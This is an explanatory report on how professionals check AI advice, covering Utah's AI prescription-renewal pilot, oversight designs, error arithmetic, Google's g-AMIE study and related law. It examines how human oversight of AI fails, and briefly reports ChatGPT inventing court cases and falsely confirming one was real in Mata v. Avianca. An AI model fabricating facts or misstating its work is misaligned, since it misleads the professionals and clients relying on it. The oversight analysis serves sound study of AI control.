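# Human review of AI advice in the professions: who verifies it, how verification is recorded, and how it shapes trust

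## AI advice and the professional who checks it

In human review of AI advice, an AI system proposes something for a particular case and a qualified person checks the proposal, normally before anyone acts on it. The proposal might be a diagnosis, a contract clause, a tax treatment or a decision on an insurance claim. The reviewer is the doctor, lawyer, accountant or claims handler who can accept, change or reject the proposal. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, because hospitals run trials and keep logs.

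Engineers call AI software that advises professionals a decision-support system. It takes in the facts of a case and returns a score, a ranked list, a marked-up image or, since language models arrived, pages of reasoned text for a person to use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks head scans for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do.

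Several steps separate the software's output from any effect on a patient. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, because people are responsible for something different at each. A prediction can be inaccurate. A recommendation can rest on bad grounds even when the prediction behind it is sound. A decision can be made by reflex when it calls for judgement, and an execution can exceed the authority of whoever carries it out. AI advice is whatever the system puts forward before a person adopts it, even if the software words it as a decision.

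### One prescription renewal, from software to patient

A patient in Utah who has taken amlodipine, a blood-pressure tablet, for years and has run out of refills would ordinarily need a doctor's office to renew it, because state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot that relaxes some of those rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot handles renewals of about 190 common medicines. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms and includes the company's description of the workflow.

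The patient opens an account, proves her identity through an outside verification firm and photographs the label on her old bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and matches the name to her identity. It then searches Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for newer prescriptions. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise it takes her through eight checks: the exact medicine and how she takes it, the condition it treats, whether it is working, side effects, interactions with her other drugs and supplements, recent changes in her health and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms.

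Next the software applies clinical guidelines and may find a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days appropriate. If the case falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or raises a safety concern, the software escalates it to a human instead of deciding it. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

For the first 250 patients, a Utah doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. If the doctor agrees, the pharmacist receives a prescription with a notice of its AI origin. Drug Topics (2026) reported that the prescription also names a Doctronic physician. If the doctor refuses the renewal or substitutes a different plan, the decision is called an override, which means that a reviewer has rejected AI advice or replaced it with their own.

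The patient sees almost none of this. She has a bottle of tablets and a doctor's name, and she can reasonably assume that a doctor looked into her case, but the name doesn't show how closely. Seven months into the pilot, when doctors were still approving every renewal, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that "the AI is still doing all the work" (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The software had taken the history, and the doctors were judging the case largely from what it had gathered.

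### In, on and over the loop

People usually call the reviewer in such a process a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human had to prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human had to authorise an attack, and to machine learning, where human feedback trained the model. The phrase now covers all three of these different jobs.

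*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two roles causally, by what happens if the human does nothing. With a human in the loop, a prescription renewal sits in a queue until a doctor approves it. Baum and Laux call this person a gate. With a human on the loop, the renewal goes out anyway, but the doctor watching can stop, alter or reverse it. They call this person a switch. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, but a button marked "approve" is a gate, while a button marked "veto" beside a countdown is a switch. On a busy afternoon, the gate leaves patients waiting for their tablets, while the switch can let them receive tablets that no doctor has considered.

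A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits and reviews totals, such as how many renewals it approved, how often doctors agreed, and how many complaints came in. Usage varies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's privacy regulator, the PDPC, treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes from EU guidance the related term "human in command" for whoever holds ultimate authority over the system. The distinction between "on" and "over" matters to the patient because someone on the loop may still be able to stop her prescription, whereas someone over the loop will see it later, counted in the totals.

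The Utah plan uses all of these positions. The first 250 patients have a doctor in the loop. For the next 1,000, the agreement requires doctors to review every decision after the prescription has gone out, though Pavelle's company has since described this stage as a 10 per cent sample. After that, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Baum and Laux class such delayed review as a form of being on the loop, with the limit that it corrects how the system behaves in future but comes too late to change the decision under review. The state office is over the loop. It approved the list of medicines and receives monthly counts of approvals, refusals and agreement with doctors.

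Delayed review lets one doctor cover far more cases. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that it will become more common for that reason as AI systems act with more autonomy. But each form of oversight has a weakness. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, approving each case becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, monitoring depends on vigilance that fades, and reviewers who look at totals notice harm to individuals late.

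### Verification, approval, audit and supervision

A person in the loop may verify AI advice or only approve it. Verification means checking the advice against evidence or professional judgement, whereas approval only lets it proceed. For example, if an AI system describes renewing a patient's amlodipine prescription as "appropriate", the doctor can verify this by comparing the patient's list of medicines with the pharmacy record and asking whether her ankles have swollen since she started the drug. A doctor who just reads the word "appropriate" and clicks has approved the renewal without verifying it.

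European law sometimes distinguishes real human review from nominal review. The EU's data protection regulation gives people special protections against decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company cannot avoid those rules merely by adding a human reviewer. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes the official guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*: if a person routinely applies automated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in *SCHUFA*. On Darapaneni and colleagues' reading of the ruling, when a lender simply adopts the score, the score itself counts as the decision. The EU's AI Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on an identification until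 at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

Auditing and supervision are both distinct from verification. An auditor reviews finished cases, usually a sample, to find out whether the checking worked. A supervisor is responsible for how the whole arrangement performs over time, including its staffing, its thresholds and the training of its reviewers. In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the radiologist who corrects the AI's report on one patient is verifying. A senior radiologist who reviews past diagnoses is auditing, and a clinical safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the tool's performance is supervising. A hospital that does one of these well may still do the others badly.

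Two more terms matter when judging whether verification succeeds. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. Ground truth is the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score AI advice. In the Utah pilot, it combines established clinical standards with physicians' decisions, so a renewal counts as correct largely because doctors would have made it.

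### The safeguard argument

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, writes that researchers who study people working with AI often assume professionals will use their expertise to correct or override the system, and so limit the damage from its flaws. Banks calls human oversight an important but unreliable safeguard. Writing out the steps between "a professional checked it" and "it is safe to rely on" makes the assumption easier to examine.

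1. A person with authority sees the advice before it can do harm.
2. That person is qualified and answerable.
3. Where the person and the AI system disagree, the person's judgement is the better guide.
4. The person detects errors in practice.
5. The record lets others check that this happened.

Therefore clients may rely on verified advice.

Members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the Doctronic pilot for clinical reasons (Utah Medical Board, 2026). They wrote that each refill calls for a fresh assessment by a licensed practitioner, who adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and makes sure that the medicine still works. Without that assessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. These are good reasons for wanting authority, qualification and clinical judgement in the process, but they do not show whether a particular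 doctor, late in a long list of renewals, would notice a new interaction.

Whether a doctor's review helps patients depends on how many of the software's errors she corrects and how many she adds. In an invented example, the software gets 40 of 1,000 renewals wrong. A doctor who corrects 30 of those errors has a catch rate of 75 per cent and leaves ten missed errors, meaning wrong advice that the reviewer lets through. If she also makes 12 false corrections, changing right advice into wrong, patients get 22 wrong results instead of the 40 they would get without review. With a catch rate of 25 per cent and the same 12 false corrections, she would miss 30 errors and patients would get 42 wrong results, slightly more than with no review. The patient needs appropriate reliance from her doctor, which means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

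The verification record in the argument's last step covers both the software's part in a case and the reviewer's. Doctronic commits to logging every decision point in its software, which covers the first part. The record also includes what the screen showed, who checked it, when, and what they changed and why. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), likewise wants organisations to define their oversight clearly and document it properly.

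Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold.

| Premise | An example of its failure |
|---|---|
| A person with authority sees the advice before it can do harm | The doctor reviews the renewal a week after the patient has begun taking the tablets. |
| That person is qualified and answerable | An office clerk with no clinical training gives the approval. |
| The person's judgement is the better guide | The software flags a real drug interaction, and the doctor wrongly dismisses it. |
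| The person detects errors in practice | The doctor passes a renewal at twice the correct dose because the summary looks complete. |
| The record lets others check | The log holds a name and the word "approved", with no trace of what the doctor examined. |

A process that sends only difficult cases to a doctor depends on the software recognising which cases are difficult. The EDPS calls confidence in that ability a common myth, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), because most systems cannot accurately identify the cases they cannot handle. Even a careful, expert and fully accountable doctor may therefore never see a patient who needed her. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A doctor who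 can formally refuse any renewal, but has no access to the patient's chart and only a minute for each case, is in roughly that position.

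## Ways of building the review loop

The safeguard argument assumes that a person with authority sees AI advice before it can do harm. Whether anyone does depends on the review loop, which determines what advice a person checks, when they check it, and what happens after a correction. There are five basic designs. A doctor can approve every case before release, or the system can release every case that no doctor stops in time. A doctor can check a sample afterwards, or see only the cases that the software escalates. Or a second person can judge the case without seeing the software's answer, so that someone can compare the two answers.

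### Five designs, step by step

A doctor who must approve every case is what Baum and Laux call a gate. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Doctronic's renewals in Utah still worked this way in November 2026. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at K Health, an online clinic. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments, then a clinician reads the transcript and talks to the patient. A physician must explicitly approve any prescription before the patient gets it.

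Alan, a telehealth company, uses an approach close to releasing AI replies unless a doctor stops them. Its chatbot Mo talks with the patient while a general practitioner follows along and has 15 minutes to rate each reply. The doctor can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and at the end reads the whole transcript and writes the patient a summary. Alan keeps high-risk conversations away from Mo. Vedadi and colleagues point out that live supervision can only grow as fast as the supply of clinicians on duty, and a patient may act on a reply while the doctor is busy elsewhere.

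In sampled review, the software sends out its answers and a reviewer later checks a random sample. Utah plans to adopt this design after the early phases of its pilot. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a briefing on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore, doctors must approve 250 renewals in each class of drug before that class moves to sampling. If so, doctors will individually approve many more than 250 renewals before sampling covers every class.

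Escalation focuses doctors' effort on the cases that the software flags as likely problems. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* describes how physicians in Utah define in advance which renewals the software may handle alone. In a more elaborate version, an Indian chatbot called ASHABot answers questions from community health workers, who receive only a few weeks of training. If it cannot answer, it forwards the question to several nurse-midwives, who vote on a consensus answer. This process also improves the system's knowledge base.

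A second independent opinion takes the most labour. The reviewer works through the evidence alone and writes down an answer, someone compares it with the software's answer, and a third person settles any disagreement. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a version of this to grade AI decisions in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. Three people with clinical backgrounds scored each decision separately, and a senior physician ruled on those where the scores differed widely. A clinic that did this for every patient would save no time by using the software.

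### When review adds errors

Seeing the advice in time is only useful if the reviewer improves it. Let e be the share of AI advice that is wrong, d the catch rate, and f the false correction rate, meaning the share of correct advice that the reviewer makes wrong. After review, patients still receive the errors that the reviewer missed, e(1 − d), and they also receive the errors that she introduced, (1 − e)f. Together:

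final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In an invented example, a doctor reviews software's answers in 1,000 cases, with a catch rate of 60 per cent and a false correction rate of 2 per cent. The software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, so it makes 50 errors. The doctor catches 30 and misses 20. She also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 950 correct answers, which is 19, so patients get 39 wrong answers instead of 50.

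If the same doctor reviews 1,000 answers from better software that is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, she misses eight of its 20 errors. She also changes 2 per cent of the 980 correct answers, or about 20, to wrong ones. Patients then receive about 28 wrong answers, compared with 20 if she had accepted every answer unchanged.

Her review breaks even when the errors she removes equal the errors she adds, so ed = (1 − e)f, which rearranges to e = f/(d + f). With these values, e is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 per cent. Below that error rate, she adds more errors than she removes. A hospital that upgrades its software and keeps the same review will still see errors fall, from 39 to 28 in this example, and may never notice that the review now adds to them.

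Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," Anderson said. The formula can't determine what accuracy is good enough, but it shows that review can do little to make up for poor software. If the software were 80 per cent accurate, the doctor in the example would leave 96 wrong answers in 1,000 uncorrected, nearly twice as many as software that is 95 per cent accurate would produce with no review.

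Errors also differ in severity, which a plain count doesn't reflect. Wrongly refusing a renewal may only delay the patient by a day and require a phone call, while catching a dangerous interaction may save a life. If a false correction does a fifth as much harm as a caught error would have done, it should count as a fifth of an error, and the break-even point drops from 3.2 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The break-even point rises when false corrections are more harmful than the errors caught, as when a doctor dismisses a true warning of a brain haemorrhage. A hospital therefore needs to know how its reviewers' mistakes affect patients, as well as how many they make.

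The table applies the same arithmetic to the other designs. Whenever the doctor reviews the software's answer, she still catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct answers. The other assumptions are also invented.

| Design | Assumption for 1,000 cases | Wrong answers reaching patients if e = 5% | If e = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 50 | 20 |
| Approval of every case | The doctor reviews all 1,000 | 39 | 28 |
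| Release unless stopped | The doctor reaches 800 in time | 41 | 26 |
| Sample afterwards | The doctor reviews 100 after release | 50 | 20 |
| Escalated cases only | The software escalates half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones | 36 | 15 |
| Second independent opinion | A doctor working alone is wrong in 10% of cases, and so is the person who settles disagreements | 19 | 14 |

Escalation works better here than having the doctor approve every case, and it takes a fraction of the work. At the 2 per cent error rate, she sees only 59 cases, of which ten (17 per cent) are wrong. That share is far above her break-even point, so reviewing these cases does more good than harm. The benefit depends on the software's ability to pick out its own mistakes. If it escalated 5 per cent of its wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones, which is no better than chance, patients would receive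 about 20 wrong answers, the same as with no review. The EDPS doubts that most systems have this ability.

The figures for a second opinion rest on a different assumption, that the question is yes-or-no and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. At the 5 per cent error rate, the two would both be wrong in only five cases and would disagree in 140, which the third person would settle. But if the cases the software gets wrong also tend to mislead doctors, as a faint shadow on a scan might, the two will agree on more wrong answers, and the third person will not review them.

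For the same doctor, d and f can also change with the workload, the screen, and whether she forms her own view before she sees the software's.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

In the July 2025 study by Vedadi and colleagues, Google tested having a doctor approve every case. The company's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) system holds diagnostic conversations with patients. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, can ask a patient anything relevant but must not give her individual medical advice, which the researchers defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her. A doctor reads the case later and supplies the advice, so the doctor does not have to be available while the patient is typing.

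The researchers built g-AMIE on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that Google has since superseded. One component interviews the patient: it takes a general history, lists possible diagnoses, asks questions to tell them apart, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. A second component checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times. After the interview, a third writes a SOAP note, a standard four-part record of what the patient reports, what can be measured, the assessment and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

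The doctor reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. The interview transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right, so she can verify the note against what the patient wrote. She can edit the note and the message, then either sign off the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

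Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The control groups were 20 doctors with at most five years' experience, ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, all barred from giving advice, as g-AMIE was. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them. Finally, 19 independent doctors rated the results.

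The reviewing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of scenarios. They accepted the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' messages equally often, and the junior doctors' messages in 80 per cent of scenarios. After review, the leading diagnosis was right in 81.7 per cent of the g-AMIE cases, compared with 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 per cent for the junior doctors. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less physician time than a full text consultation.

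The doctors' edits to the g-AMIE drafts improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 scenarios, worsened it in 13 (21.7 per cent) and made no difference to its quality in 43. The diagnosis was therefore no better in 93.3 per cent of scenarios, a figure that matches the acceptance rate only by coincidence. The doctors did better with the human drafts, improving 20 per cent of the junior doctors' diagnoses and about 17 per cent of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, since review can add more to a weak draft than to a strong one. The match is only rough, because the raters judged degrees of quality and the formula uses only right and wrong answers.

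Some of the decline may come from how the raters judged the notes. The reviewing doctors often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by cutting the reasons for its list of diagnoses, and a rater may mark a shorter note down even if the patient would get the same care. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that reviewers and raters had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the billing office. The reviewers did, however, consistently correct invented or misremembered details in g-AMIE's notes.

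The setting limits the other findings too. The patients were actors communicating by text, and neither control group had training in taking a history without giving advice, an unusual task for a doctor. The researchers think the study probably underestimates clinicians. The time saving comes from a comparison with consultations in an earlier study, so it does not measure how long the same doctors would have taken to see these patients themselves. In interviews, the reviewing doctors complained that they could not easily contact the patient and found the work mentally demanding.

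This design worked fairly well at ensuring that a person saw the advice first. In six of the 60 g-AMIE interviews, the rater saw some sign of individual advice that no doctor had checked, but never a definite case. This judgement was hard to make consistently. Three raters who labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80 per cent of them.

### What Utah's draft counts as review

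On 24 November 2026, Utah's AI policy office and state representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance" for the 2027 session. The office calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out the draft's main provisions.

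Review is meaningful, under the draft, if a licensed provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. The drafters then exclude five arrangements:

1. The provider checks only a sample of the outputs.
2. The provider checks the output after it has reached the patient.
3. The provider confirms only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
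4. The output goes ahead unless the provider stops it.
5. The provider cannot judge each output properly, because the caseload is too heavy, the time too short or the information too thin.

Requiring a doctor to approve every case can meet this definition, and g-AMIE fits it closely because it separates the interview from the advice. Doctronic's first phase also fits if each doctor has the time and information to judge the renewal. The last exclusion matters most here because it can disqualify even a doctor who formally approves every case. Officials will struggle to enforce it without figures for doctors' caseloads and reading times.

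A system that releases the AI's advice unless a doctor stops it does not provide meaningful review, however attentive the doctor is. Neither does the stage of the Utah pilot in which doctors would check every renewal after the prescription has gone out. Checking a sample of cases after release also fails, because it is both partial and late. With escalation, patients whose cases go to a doctor may receive meaningful review, but everyone else receives none, so the system as a whole does not qualify.

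An independent second opinion less obviously satisfies the wording. A doctor who assesses the patient without seeing the software's answer has evaluated the individual but not "the specific output". A licensed provider would also have to compare the two answers before anything reached the patient. This step is easy to add, and without it the second opinion would do little good.

A system that fails the definition can still be legal. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a provider decides. Directive systems act under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews the action. Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. Directive and integrated autonomous systems may operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Doctronic already has. Because the definition excludes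 sampled review, a system reviewed only by sampling stays under closer state supervision. The draft's liability rules also depend on these classes.

The main reason to exclude sampling is that it protects almost no patients at the time of renewal. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supports the state medical board's view that renewals often require individual judgement, but a patient whose file isn't sampled gets none from a doctor. Sampling also often misses rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a 10 per cent sample has a one in ten chance of including it. A doctor who catches 60 per cent of the dangerous renewals they review therefore has a 6 per cent chance overall of finding it, and only after the patient has received the tablets.

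However, once software is accurate enough, a doctor who reviews every case may add more errors than she removes. If she samples cases afterwards instead, she leaves the good answers alone and can spend ten times as long on each case she reads. Some patients would otherwise get no renewal at all, since, as Tanner notes, people in areas short of doctors may struggle to see one just to continue a medicine. Companies have an obvious interest in this argument. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported three more Utah pilots that could eventually supply care plans and medicines without human review.

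The argument for sampling depends on good data on error rates, which small samples do not provide. Suppose a doctor checks 100 renewals, recognises every error and finds five. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. That range includes the break-even point of 3.2 per cent from the earlier example, so the state would not know whether reviewing every case would help or hurt patients. If she checked 1,000 and found 50 errors, the range would shrink to roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent, and she could be fairly confident that review was worthwhile.

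Utah's drafters are right to exclude sampled review from the definition. On the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page, officials say they want a rule that puts responsibility where the real decision was made, and a doctor who reads one renewal in ten has not decided the other nine. But the definition covers who looked at what and when, so meeting it is not evidence that a system is better for patients. A state that wanted such evidence would have to sample cases from systems that qualify and systems that don't, and compare their error rates.

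### After a correction

For a single renewal, the process ends when the doctor substitutes her own plan for the software's and the patient follows it. In a hospital, the software may go on advising about the same patient for days, so it matters what it does with the doctor's correction. Chen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by replaying real hospital admissions and teaching cases to AI systems one stage at a time. At each stage, usually a day with new test results, a system had only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions.

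They stopped each replay at the system's first serious error and restarted it from that point with different feedback. One version of the system received no correction, and another received only a rejection and an instruction to reconsider. Two more received a full correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the clinical reason for it, one as a structured form and the other as ordinary prose. Clinicians then rated the next two stages for 150 of these errors, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

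The system fixed the error by the next stage in 24.8 per cent of cases after a bare rejection, 73.6 per cent after a structured correction and 72.6 per cent after a correction in prose. A doctor who presses "reject" without giving a reason is therefore likely to see the same mistake again the next day.

However, fixing the error often did not make the patient's care safe. Within two stages, 30.2 per cent of structured corrections were followed by a new, unrelated decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 19.7 per cent of bare rejections. The difference is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 19 percentage points. Of every 100 errors that received a structured correction, about 40 ended in a safe recovery, 21 were repaired but followed by a new unsafe decision, 13 were repaired by a decision that was still clinically inadequate, and 26 persisted.

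Chen and colleagues found few corrections that were themselves dangerous. Their explanation is that a correction can go out of date. For example, a doctor might tell the system on Monday to start a blood thinner, and a scan on Tuesday might show bleeding. If the system kept following Monday's instruction, it would be giving dangerous advice on a doctor's authority. Claims that the new evidence did not support made up 21 per cent of the new unsafe problems after a structured correction and 13 per cent after a bare rejection. This fits their explanation, but the experiment did not trace each new problem to the wording of a correction.

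A review loop for continuing care should therefore ask the reviewer why she rejected the advice, send her the system's next decision about that patient, and prompt her to recheck her own correction when new results arrive. Checking only the final diagnosis would miss most of this. In the same study's hospital cases, 55.2 per cent of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action, and a reviewer can easily overlook a test or treatment that the software never mentioned.

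The audit has gaps that matter when designing such a loop. No real patient received the advice, and systems got no result when they requested a test the hospital had never performed. The researchers prepared the corrections from the evidence in the file and screened them, taking more care than a doctor on a busy ward could. They followed each case for only two further stages, so the results do not show whether a corrected system avoids the same mistake with the next patient.

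Someone has to arrange separately for what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look across many cases and retrain the system, redesign it, or change how people work with it. To do this, they need the reviewers' corrections in enough detail to tell a faulty drug rule from one unusual patient. Feeding corrections back also makes a wrong correction more harmful. If a doctor wrongly refuses one renewal, one patient goes without her tablets, but if the software learns from that refusal, it may refuse renewals to every later patient with the same history.

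## Who may verify, and who answers for mistakes

Reviewers' corrections can do harm, so it matters who makes them. The second premise of the safeguard argument is that the reviewer is qualified and answerable. But calling a doctor "qualified" to check a prescription renewal can mean any of five things: she holds a licence, is competent in the case at hand, understands the AI system, is independent of the company that sells it, or has the authority to say no. A person can meet any one of these conditions without the other four, as in these invented examples.

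| Qualification | Someone who has only this one |
|---|---|
| A licence | A dermatologist on the software company's payroll who has not managed blood pressure for 20 years, has had no training on the software, and can only attach comments to a renewal |
| Competence in the case | A retired cardiologist with a lapsed licence, whom the company pays for opinions it may ignore and who has never seen the software work |
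| Understanding of the AI system | A company engineer who knows that the software misreads blurred labels, but has no medical training and cannot stop a renewal |
| Independence from the seller | A patients' representative on an unpaid advisory panel |
| Authority to say no | The company's operations manager, who can block any renewal but knows little about medicine or the software |

Each gap allows a different kind of error. The dermatologist may not connect a patient's swollen ankles with her amlodipine. A doctor who doesn't know about the blurred labels has no special reason to compare the dose with the photograph. A doctor paid by the seller may notice a doubtful renewal but assume the software is right, and a reviewer without authority may see the error but be unable to stop the prescription.

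### What a licence adds

A licensed doctor has passed examinations and trained under supervision, and a public body can revoke her licence if she practises badly. Her patients can sue her, and she normally carries insurance that would pay them.

At its meeting on 21 May 2026, Utah's medical licensing board interviewed several doctors on probation. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that it supported suspending one doctor's licence after hearing that his reports were missing and that he had failed an audit of his continuing education. It also asked that another doctor's new supervisor attend that doctor's next interview. A board cannot call a chatbot in for an interview like this. Public Citizen, writing about AI products that companies market as doctors, points out that no software holds a medical licence or takes on a professional's ethical duties.

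A licence is much weaker evidence about a particular case. In the United States a medical licence covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist may lawfully renew a prescription for a blood thinner. Her licensing exams probably did not cover the software whose advice she is checking, and passing them does not show that she read this patient's file today.

Some lawmakers want to license the software itself. Perrone reports bills to do so in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The idea is partly sound, because a state could test software on far more cases than it could a medical student, and could withdraw the licence if the software did badly. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed playbook, and Bressman told Perrone that officials should have demanded data on refills before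 the launch. Even if software were licensed, a person or a company would still have to answer for its mistakes, because software has no career or savings to lose.

In Utah, a prescription can carry a doctor's name with only part of this protection. In an October 2025 agreement with Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce several rules, including rules on unprofessional conduct, against a doctor working for the company who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber". The promise covers only doctors who have no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who reviews a renewal is arguably more than the named prescriber, so the promise may not cover her. Once most renewals go out unreviewed, however, the named doctor could be someone the division has agreed not to discipline for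 that renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives a different impression. Officials write that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", and their list of changes to the Doctronic contract does not include this clause. Patients do keep their right to sue, and companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol anyone. A patient whose renewal no doctor reads would therefore keep the financial protection that comes with a licensed prescriber but lose much of the disciplinary protection. She would benefit from a doctor's knowledge only through the protocol that physicians wrote for the software.

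### What the EU and the FDA require

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that an overseer can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and override it. Under Article 26, the user organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Both articles start to apply in December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including many medical devices.

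Neither article requires the reviewer to hold a licence or be independent of the seller, although other laws may reserve the underlying decision for a licensed professional. McClune (2026) complains in the column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has specified who this person is or how anyone will enforce the rule. McClune describes companies that dismissed senior staff to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors to supervise it. These contractors may know the work better than anyone, but if their next contract depends on the manager who bought the software, they need some courage to keep rejecting its output.

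US law addresses verification through its rules on software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance on this condition, revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The FDA also recommends that they alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. Software that analyses medical images counts as a device however well its developers explain it.

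For an amlodipine renewal, this would mean showing the doctor the patient's answers, the pharmacy record and the guideline the software applied, with a warning if the software found no recent blood pressure reading. The condition requires only that the doctor be able to check, so a developer can meet it even if every doctor who uses the software clicks "approve" without reading.

Software that renews prescriptions without a professional reading them first is unlikely to meet the condition. Perrone reports that some experts think Doctronic already falls under FDA regulation, while the company's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had authorised no AI chatbots.

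### Lawyers and the duty to check

American lawyers have a more personal duty. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association accepted that the right amount of checking varies with the AI tool and the task. But whatever level of review a lawyer chooses, "the lawyer is fully responsible for the work on behalf of the client" (quoted in National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI*, 2026).

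*Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court, is the best-known example of a failure to verify AI advice. A lawyer suing an airline used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. When he asked whether one of them was real, it said yes. A colleague had the licence, the competence to look up the cases and full authority to refuse, but he signed and filed the document without checking them because he trusted a man he had worked with for more than 25 years. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

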